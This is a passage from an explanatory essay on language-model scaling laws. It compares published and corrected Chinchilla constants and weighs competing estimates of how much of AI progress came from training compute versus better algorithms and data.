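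For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the published constants give a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. A laboratory with ten times the compute can increase size and data by a factor of √10 each, or keep the data fixed and train a model ten times as large.

| Training run | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
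|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the compute, size and data both 3.2 times as large | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Ten times the compute, same data | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited compute, same data | 1.85 | 1.89 |

If the amount of data is fixed, a larger model can reduce the size penalty towards zero but not the data penalty, so the loss can't fall below the figure in the last row. With either set of constants, a hundredfold increase in compute, split equally between model size and data, would bring the loss below that limit.

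With the published constants, the predicted loss is 1.859 if the laboratory puts the whole tenfold increase into data, slightly better than the 1.865 from equal growth. The same error in the constants produced both this result and the 70 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, equal growth does best.

### How much compute can replace missing data?

Suppose a laboratory wants to match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter run but has fewer tokens. It can compensate with a larger model, and the formula gives the training compute it would need:

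| Training data | Compute needed, corrected constants | Compute needed, published constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 1× | 1× |
| 0.7 trillion tokens | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| 0.35 trillion tokens | 3.7× | about 550× |
| 0.175 trillion tokens | impossible | impossible |

On the corrected figures, making up for half the data takes little extra compute, because small shifts around the best balance between model size and data hardly change the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar with their own law: a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needed at most 20% more compute. Further from the balance, the extra compute needed rises quickly. The laboratory can offset a higher data penalty only by reducing the size penalty, which is 0.081 in the corrected formula. Cutting the data to an eighth raises the data penalty by 0.086, so even an infinitely large model could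 not fully offset it.

The two columns use constants from the same experiments, but their estimates of the compute needed to replace three-quarters of the data differ by a factor of about 150. That gap is a reason not to rely on any particular exchange rate.

The laboratory may need even more compute than the corrected formula implies. With 0.35 trillion tokens, it would need a model of about a trillion parameters, leaving only a third of a token per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with such low ratios (below 0.4) from their fit because the losses were far worse than the formula predicted. Some runs in that group had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, and the team could not explain why.

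More recent work also finds the formula less reliable away from the ratios in the original experiments. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to runs that all had the same number of tokens per parameter, then predicted the loss at other ratios. The Chinchilla formula had an average R² of 0.78 and the 2020 formula 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. DeepMind's experiments covered many ratios, so the Chinchilla formula fitted to them is less exposed to this problem, but it may not be the best one available. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the 2020 and Chinchilla formulas, and in one test of extrapolation in model size, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

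All these calculations assume that the model sees each token once. A developer who is short of text can also repeat it, but predicting the effect requires a different scaling law.

Developers also make the opposite trade and train a small model on more data than the rule recommends. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and that the rule leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter one if it had 2.6 times the data, or about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more compute, but every later answer would take about half as much. For a company with many users, the savings outweigh the extra training compute, so a laboratory that trains smaller models may still believe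 in scale.

### Better methods change the formula

The formula has terms for size and data but none for algorithms. A better training method changes the constants or the exponents, and the difference matters a great deal for forecasts. If a laboratory always chooses the best balance, the formula reduces to

L − E = K/C^γ

where K is a constant and γ = αβ/(α+β). The difference L − E is the "reducible" loss, the part that better training could remove. With the corrected constants, γ is 0.178.

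If a new method lowers K by 10% and leaves γ unchanged, the old method would need (1/0.9)^(1/0.178) = 1.8 times the compute to match it, whatever the size of the run. If the method instead raises γ from 0.15 to 0.18, its compute-equivalent gain grows as C^(1/6), or tenfold for every millionfold increase in compute. Such a method might be barely worth using in a university laboratory but decisive for a company with a huge cluster of chips.

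Some improvements seem to change the exponent, and others mainly the constant. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed the exponent. Undoing four later improvements to the Transformer, including its activation functions and its way of tracking word order, hardly moved the exponent, so these had mostly changed the constant. However, the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, and the history of the 2020 law is a reason for caution about exponents from such small models. Kaplan and colleagues offer some independent support for the difference between LSTMs and Transformers. They found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones, and only the Transformers kept benefiting from the longer context.

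The gain from a better training method can also shrink with scale. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up and better-tuned settings lowered the loss a lot in small runs but only marginally in their larger ones. Lowering the learning rate during training helped at every scale they tested. A laboratory that chose its methods using only small trials could therefore pick the wrong ones.

The exponents also indicate how much algorithms might improve. Hoffmann and colleagues note that α and β are both below one half, the value they take from theory for simple cases, and urge researchers to raise them. If both reached one half, γ would be 0.25, and halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute, compared with 49 times under the corrected constants. Nobody knows whether any practical method could raise the exponents that far for language.

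The choice of data can also change the formula, because D measures the number of tokens, not their quality. When the DeepMind team repeated its analysis on computer code, the size exponent was 0.53. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which better data favoured larger models with fewer tokens per parameter.

A scaling law fitted to LSTMs in 2016 would have underestimated the gains possible from the next decade's compute, because its exponent would have been wrong. Extrapolating today's laws similarly assumes that laboratories will have more compute and data but no better methods, so it cannot show whether algorithms will matter more in the coming decade than in the last.

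### Steady progress at a rising price

Both people who expect a lot from compute and people who expect less can cite these curves. In the same paper, Kaplan and colleagues reported "no signs of deviation" from their trends at the largest scales they tested and wrote that power laws bring diminishing returns.

The case for treating scaling laws as regular is that few technologies let developers predict the result of an investment so far ahead. The largest compute budget in the DeepMind team's second method was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chinchilla used almost 200 times as much compute and outperformed Gopher, as the team had predicted. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single comparison between two large models, but it was a demanding test because the result went against the field's usual practice.

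The case for diminishing returns rests on the same numbers. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.157. Ten times the compute lowers it to 0.104, and a hundred times lowers it to 0.069. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first but reduces the loss by only two-thirds as much.

These descriptions are consistent because, under a power law, exponential growth in compute reduces the reducible loss by a constant percentage each year. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, the 49-fold increase needed to halve the reducible loss takes about two and a half years. If compute only doubled every year, it would take more than five and a half years. Someone who shares CSET's 2022 forecast of slower growth in compute can therefore accept the scaling laws and still expect slower progress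 from compute.

The remaining room for improvement is also uncertain. The floor, E, is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model anywhere near it. The original fit put it at 1.69 and the corrected one at 1.82, which puts Chinchilla's reducible loss at either 0.25 or 0.16. The 2020 law had no such floor. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that the loss could not fall to zero, and calculated that its own equations would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. It suggested that Transformers might reach their best possible performance there. The largest known training run has since used about 500 times as much compute. The contradiction came from the slow growth in data that the 2020 law recommended, so it was not good evidence of a general limit on Transformers.

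### Lower loss and greater capability

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would not know what the model could do. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy words and common phrases, so a model could improve a lot at arithmetic while its average loss barely changed. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden-looking changes in capability. They also suggested that a small reduction could matter a great deal once a model was close to the lowest achievable loss. If so, the gains in usefulness from additional inputs need not shrink, even as the reductions in loss do.

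A small difference in predicted loss can accompany a large difference in test scores. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of about 1%, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. It did better than Gopher on 51 subjects and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. In college mathematics it scored 32%, compared with Gopher's 37%. Some subjects have only about a hundred questions, so chance may explain part of these lower scores, but the formula could not have predicted which skills would improve most.

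Researchers can also relate compute directly to test scores instead of to loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. It measures performance in log-odds, ln(y/(1−y)), where y is the share of correct answers, because earlier work had found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. Ten times the training compute added 0.79 to the log-odds when developer and release period were held constant.

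The odds of a correct answer therefore rise 2.2-fold. A model that scored 10% would reach about 20%, one that scored 50% would reach 69%, and one that scored 90% would reach only 95%. The same increase in compute raises scores most in the middle of the range, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout. A benchmark that levels off near 100% is thus weak evidence that scaling has stopped working, and rapid gains in the middle of the range are equally weak evidence that it has sped up.

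Such a forecast is imprecise for a single model. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, although its share was much larger for the very best ones. After accounting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. With the same training compute, that difference is enough for one model to score 65% and the other 35%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the factor was 186, which suggests that some developers had worked specifically on mathematics.

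These results cover models released up to March 2025. The team calculated compute as 6ND, which counts pre-training compute but leaves out most of the compute used afterwards. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference have their own scaling curves, and both can raise a model's test scores without changing its pre-training loss.

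## How much of past progress came from each input?

In recent years, training compute has probably supplied between a quarter and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. The range is wide because researchers know roughly how fast training compute has grown but disagree about how fast software has improved. For language models, their central estimates of software progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Compute contributed more than software if the lowest estimate is right, and much less if the highest is. The largest study of individual models attributes the performance of the best ones mostly to compute, but it relies on some doubtful compute figures and leaves out reasoning models.

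### Two ways to measure software progress

One method tracks how much training compute is needed to reach a fixed test score over time. A researcher finds the first model to reach the score, then looks for later models that reached it with less compute. Suppose the first model to score 50% used 10²⁴ FLOP, and two years later another matched it with 10²² FLOP. The compute needed would have fallen 100-fold, or tenfold a year. If several models each lowered the compute needed, the researcher draws a line through them and reads the yearly rate from its slope.

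This method takes few assumptions, but the answer can depend heavily on the chosen score. If the score is easy, better algorithms seem to have saved little compute, because an early model might reach it with only slightly more. They seem to have saved far more if the score is hard, because the same model might need an almost unlimited amount. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* found that changing the score could change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about ten.

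The other method is regression, which fits a formula to many models at once. In its simplest form the formula is

performance = k × log₁₀(training compute) + g × date + constant

where k is the gain from ten times the compute and g is the gain from one year of better software at the same compute. If k is 10 points and g is 5 points, a year of software progress is worth half a factor of ten, or about 3.2 times the compute. In general the yearly rate is 10^(g/k).

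Regression uses all the data, but it has trouble separating the effects of compute and software because later models usually had both more compute and better software. If the fitted value of k is too low, the formula attributes too much of the improvement to software and overestimates the rate of software progress.

### Estimates up to 2024

In a 2020 study for OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 published image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Because they ran the training themselves, they did not have to guess anyone's compute. However, they tested only one level of performance, AlexNet's, which was fairly easy to reach by 2019.

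*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* estimated the faster nine-month doubling from a regression on about a hundred models, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. It also attributed roughly 45% of the gains in image recognition to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets.

For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the Chinchilla formula and multiplied the model size N and the data D by factors for software quality:

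L = E + A/(N·q_N)^α + B/(D·q_D)^β

The factors q_N and q_D both grow exponentially with the calendar year. Raising q_N has the same effect on the loss as enlarging the model, and raising q_D has the same effect as adding data. The team fitted the formula to models released between 2012 and 2023 and concluded that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold reduction each year. After a data update, Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times for this yearly reduction. The paper covers only pre-training, so it leaves out most of what developers have since done to improve models after that stage.

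### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Studies of newer models mostly found faster progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest of these estimates and separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve through better software if compute stayed the same.

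Catch-up may well be faster, because developers can use distillation and learn from other companies' successes what is worth trying. It is also easier to observe, because measuring progress at the frontier requires estimating how an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone had given it.

Scher measured catch-up between 2023 and 2025. He measured capability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks, and took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates. He then fitted a separate line for each level of the index, in steps of five points. The yearly rates ranged from 2.1 to about 30,000, with a median of 16. Their weighted average, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was 57, which he rounds to the 60 in his title.

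The weighted average of 60 depends heavily on one level. At an index score of 45, the line is fitted to models released within seven months of each other, which produces the rate of 30,000. Without that level, the average would be about 25. Scher himself expects less catch-up in the following year, about 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that a method with such scattered results was unreliable. He suspected that two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were responsible for the results, since their developers had apparently used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms. Scher removed both and got the same median of 16 and an average of 44, and Shah withdrew the claim about the two models. Shah still thought the results were too high, because developers may train newer models more closely for benchmarks and reasoning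 models shift some compute from training to inference. But he agreed that a threefold rate was too low for catch-up, and his own forecast for one level of the index implied a 13-fold fall in the next year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed a different weakness. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so few of them cover a long period. The team combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Two models can be compared on this scale even if they never took the same test. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

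C = k ln F + b

Here b represents the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from families of models that one developer had trained in different sizes with the same methods and data, so that the effects of compute and software would not be confused. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With that value of k, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

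The estimated rate depends heavily on the choice of model family. Llama 2 has a slope of 0.20, which gives a rate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which gives 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed. After also allowing for statistical error, they put the range at 1 to 50 times a year.

They also tried other methods on much the same data. Estimating k from all the models together gave a rate of 2.7, while a simple regression on compute and date gave 20. Tracking fixed levels of capability gave a median rate of 10, with rates for individual levels ranging from 2 to 400. Most of the disagreement about software progress in the wider literature therefore also appears within this one paper, where differences in authors or periods can't explain it.

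Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a slower rate of 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×, according to Epoch AI's 2026 review of the estimates. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and led two of the studies in it, gives a personal best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says his number could change from one day to the next. Unlike most published figures, he intends his to include all post-training. He cites a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests, which estimates based on pre-training would miss.

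He considers several-fold yearly progress likely partly because different approaches yield that rate. But the approaches rely on some of the same people and data. Ho led both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone study, and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI. A systematic error in those figures could affect several estimates. Epoch AI derives a rate of 2 to 5 times a year from the simpler comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b.

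Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts the faster figures. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings for training it, better architectures and training procedures have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, some 600 times as much. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9 a year. He guesses that this factor of 100 is the product of 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering optimisations.

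Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and the split is his guess. The total is more informative because it comes from the cost of two actual training runs. Like Scher's rates, it measures catch-up, but it is lower, perhaps because it covers an older period and a much lower level of capability.

Byrnes also criticises a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year in 2025. Amodei's figure includes better ways of running models on the hardware. If a company's chips do useful work 40% of the time and its engineers raise that to 60%, the company performs more operations, so the gain already appears in its training compute. Counting it again as a software gain would exaggerate the growth of effective compute.

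### Why the regressions may be biased

*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses a formula that treats all developers as having equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could badly distort the result. Some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and each one decides how much compute and data to use after testing its algorithms in small experiments.

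The distortion could go either way. If the companies with the best algorithms also do the largest training runs, some of the gains from software are attributed to scale, and the estimate of software progress is too low. But a company with much better algorithms might lead the market with a modest run, while a rival makes up for poor algorithms with a huge one. Large runs would then look less useful than they are, and the estimate would be too high.

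Whitfill shows the effect in a simplified case where only data limits the model. The rate of software progress is then β_year/β, where β measures how strongly the loss falls as data increases and β_year measures how strongly it falls with each passing year. Controlled experiments such as DeepMind's put β at about 0.37. The 2024 regression put it at about 0.04, which is consistent with scale having compensated for weak algorithms. Correcting β alone would make the rate about nine times slower. A threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13%, because growth of 13% a year takes nine years to compound to roughly threefold.

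Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its dataset. In a simulation with the paper's real dataset sizes and dates, Whitfill set the true rate at 45% a year and varied the correlation between data and algorithm quality. The regression gave 93% when the correlation was −0.5 and 16.5% when it was 0.5. These results depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, so they show only how large the bias could be. Ho, whose own paper is the target, concedes in the Epoch AI review that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

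The main estimate in the Rosetta Stone study is less exposed to this problem. Models in the same family share their algorithms and data, so differences in software can't distort the slope k. But the sample is very small, with only three families of four models each, all from one company. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers themselves assign the compute or the algorithms, which would avoid both problems.

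### What the rates imply for compute's share

Because training compute and software multiply, the logarithms of their growth rates add up. If training compute grows c-fold a year and software improves s-fold, compute's share of the growth is

ln c / (ln c + ln s)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* used yearly growth factors of 4.5 for compute (c) and 3 for software (s). Their natural logarithms are 1.50 and 1.10, so compute's share of progress is 1.50/2.60, or 58%. If software instead improves tenfold a year, the logarithm of s is 2.30 and compute's share falls to 1.50/3.80, or 40%.

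| Yearly software progress | Source of the rate | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 68% |
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 58% |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 46% |
| 10× | Best guess in the Epoch AI review | 40% |
| 20× | Scher's own expectation | 33% |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 28% |

Compute and software contribute equally if software also improves 4.5-fold a year. That rate lies within the ranges around the main estimates from Scher, Epoch AI and both studies led by Ho, so none of them shows which input contributed more. Uncertainty about training compute matters much less. If compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI's newer figures indicate, every share in the table would rise by less than two percentage points.

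Whitfill's correction would change compute's share far more. If software improved by only 13% a year, compute would account for over 90% of the growth.

The balance may also have shifted over time. OpenAI's figures for 2012 to 2018 put compute's share of progress at 80%. Since then, training compute has grown more slowly, while most estimates of software progress have gone up. Some of that apparent rise could be because the early estimates measure progress in image recognition and the later ones measure progress in language.

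The capability scale in the Rosetta Stone study offers another way to estimate the split. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that software alone would have added about 0.3, a little over half, with training compute held fixed. This is a useful check because the scale measures what models can do rather than effective compute, which is only an input to capability. But the 0.3 figure depends on the same small set of Llama models as the sixfold rate.

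Other estimates put software's share lower. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an analysis in the 2024 paper attributed 5% to 40% of the progress in language models to software, while Epoch AI's website attributed 35%. According to the post, Ho said the website's figure was probably higher because it assumed slower growth in compute.

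Data has no separate share in this kind of accounting, because its amount counts towards training compute and its quality towards software. Rates of software progress based on catch-up may also overstate how much software contributed to the most capable models.

### What separates the best models from the rest

Mertens and colleagues did not assume that all developers had the same software. Their regression on 809 models is

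ln(y/(1−y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro and C is its training compute. The period term captures methods that spread across the whole field. The developer term captures lasting advantages of one company, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce" and which may include good data or the use of a larger model as a teacher. The residual is whatever else made an individual model better or worse than expected.

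Differences between developers explained about 14% of the variation in performance across all the models, less than half as much as compute did. The analysis left 47% unexplained. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as the small developers in the sample, and DeepSeek about 2.3 times. A high ratio could reflect better general techniques or training aimed at the kind of question in the test, and the method can't distinguish between them.

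The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Ten times the compute added 0.79, so the shared gain was equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5 times the compute. This is about 3.5 times a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. All of the gain had appeared by the period in between, and the estimate shows no further shared progress after that. Among the ten major developers alone, the gain was only about 2.2-fold and could have been due to chance.

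To see what drove progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. They also compared two small models, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B. Both scored a little over 15%, but Minitron used about a fiftieth of the compute.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
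|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and compute alone would have accounted for more than the whole increase. Compute's share of each model's performance rose from 77% for Llama 2 to 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares are the basis for the study's headline claim that 80% to 90% of frontier performance comes from scale.

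The result is the reverse for the small models. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to offsetting a 50-fold cut in compute. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, they found that the compute needed to reach 15% had fallen by a factor of nearly 8,000.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. To build the best model in the world, a company needs more compute than rivals who have also adopted every known technique. A company that only wants to match an older level of performance can use any method found since then, and can learn from models that already perform at that level. Technique therefore appears to account for most of the fall in the price of existing capabilities, and compute for most of the improvement from one record-holding model to the next.

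### How far the frontier result can be trusted

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues estimated it at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, using inputs from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of models and their datasets. Their estimate is 5,000 times the training compute of Llama 2 70B and eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. An overestimate would also help to explain the large negative term for the individual model, because GPT-4.5 would appear to perform poorly for its compute.

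The frontier result still holds after a correction of this size. If GPT-4.5 had used as much compute as Grok 4 and the slope stayed at 0.79, compute would still account for about 2.2 of the 2.5 points.

Mertens and colleagues were aware of the problem and repeated their analysis without any figures from LifeArchitect.ai. In that version, DeepSeek V3 is the best model of the last period, scoring 73.2%. It used about 80 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute is still the largest contributor, at 1.5 points. But the four parts of the published breakdown sum to 1.2 points, while the printed total is 2.5 and the scores imply a rise of 1.8.

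The study's compute figure for DeepSeek V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also looks much too high. For a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Shah quotes an Epoch AI estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴, about a seventeenth as much. The likely reason is that the formula 6ND counts all of a model's parameters unless adjusted, while DeepSeek V3 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would account for only about 0.5 of the 1.8 points, and better techniques would explain most of the improvement even in the best model left in the sample.

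The claim that scale drives the frontier is therefore well supported for GPT-4.5, whose developer had enormous compute, but not for DeepSeek V3. A full correction would require new compute estimates for every mixture-of-experts model in the dataset and could also change the slope.

The choice of benchmark seems to matter less. On difficult mathematics problems, compute's share of performance at the frontier was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last, and the shared efficiency gain was 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on the other benchmark. But both tests have questions with definite answers, and neither measures longer tasks such as writing and testing a program.

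### Progress without much more training compute

The models in the study date from before April 2025, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, for lack of data on the compute those models use while answering. As a result, the study's best model, GPT-4.5, was not the most capable one available. It scores 2.09 on the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, while o1 scores 2.28 at its highest setting. When Mertens and colleagues added the reasoning models, compute's share of progress at the frontier fell but remained the largest.

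Later frontier models fit the study's conclusion less well. GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on the same scale, about a year's worth of progress at the usual rate, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's review reports that, in the year before its publication, capabilities across the field also improved without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the most likely explanation. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, but that more compute for initial training still helps.

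Progress sped up despite a pause in the growth of training compute. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.35 units of capability a year before the spring of 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. If training compute had been responsible for 80% to 90% of all improvement, the pause should have slowed progress sharply.

Some of those gains still came from inference compute, which estimates of software progress leave out. When a model scores higher because it reasons for longer, the training compute needed for that score appears to have fallen, so the improvement counts as better software.

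## How much of what is called algorithmic progress is really compute or data?

Estimates of software progress can mislabel other sources of improvement besides longer reasoning. Some methods save more compute the larger the training run, so the measured gain grows as developers scale up, even if nobody invents anything new. Most estimates also count improvements in training data as algorithmic progress. Experiments that try to separate these effects suggest that both are large, and that the many small refinements to the Transformer since 2017 have contributed much less than the usual yearly rates imply. But the experiments are small, and they leave out post-training.

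### Parallel and diverging scaling curves

On a log-log graph of reducible loss against training compute, a method that follows a scaling law gives a straight, falling line. Two methods with the same exponent give parallel lines, so the horizontal distance between them, the compute-equivalent gain, is the same at every scale. If the new method has a better exponent, its line is steeper and the gain grows with scale. Such a method is called a scale-dependent improvement.

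Suppose the old method has a reducible loss of K₁/C₁^a and the new one K₂/C₂^b, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute each uses. Setting the losses equal gives the gain:

C₁/C₂ = (K₁/K₂)^(1/a) × C₂^(b/a − 1)

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured scaling exponents of a = 0.067 for LSTMs and b = 0.093 for modern Transformers. The gain from switching to a Transformer therefore grows as C₂^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

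In the paper's training runs, the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew as the target loss fell. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. These figures come from the latest version of the paper. Epoch AI's figures for the same comparison, 6.3 and 26, come from the first version, published in November 2025.

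### Taking the Transformer apart

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implied that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but nobody had traced that gain to particular inventions. To explain it, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

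| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the inputs of each layer instead of the outputs | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights, instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation, instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Best instead of worst of three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

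No single change doubled efficiency, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. That product, including the switch from LSTMs, implies that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this loss, but the measured figure was 7.9. (This is the same 7.9 as before, since a loss of 5.3 is a reducible loss of 3.4 plus an assumed floor of 1.9.) For four changes made since the original Transformer, the product is 3.55, but the fitted curves gave a combined gain of only 1.33.

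A likely reason is that developers tune the parts of a model to work together. An old part then does more harm in a modern Transformer than it did in its original setting, which exaggerates the value of its replacement. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 for the four changes, much closer to the prediction.

The team could not test everything, so it took rough estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by 7.9, these give about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

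### A 3,360-fold gain, mostly from two changes

Scale can fill most of this gap. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, and reconstructed the gain since the LSTM:

| Source | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by the 2020 rule | 352× | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
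| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold progress a year, but it is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000. The team suggests that data selection, better tokenisation or many small inventions could explain the rest.

The switch to the Chinchilla rule also saves more compute at larger scales, but here the reason is that the 2020 advice on model size was nearly right for small runs and became worse as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7 figure from the original Chinchilla constants; the corrected constants give about 2.4. Using them would shift some credit to the Transformer without changing the total, because the team measured the combined gain from the two changes and then divided it between them. Nobody knows how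 closely most developers followed either rule, so the division is partly hypothetical.

At 2017 compute levels, the Transformer was already worth a factor of about 77. The same curves put its advantage at well over 1,000 by 2023, but that increase mostly required larger training runs. Because the initial gain required a new idea, it would be wrong to conclude that 88% of algorithmic progress was really compute.

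### Why the measured rate depends on the reference method

In an example similar to one in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a laboratory adopts the Transformer in 2018 and changes only the size of its training runs until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, a researcher who compares the laboratory's models with LSTMs will report tenfold algorithmic progress over seven years, while one who compares them with the 2018 Transformer will report none.

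Gundlach and colleagues consider a similar case, a series of mixture-of-experts models of increasing size. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at a constant factor of 2. A high growth rate relative to an old method therefore doesn't show that developers are improving on the methods they use today.

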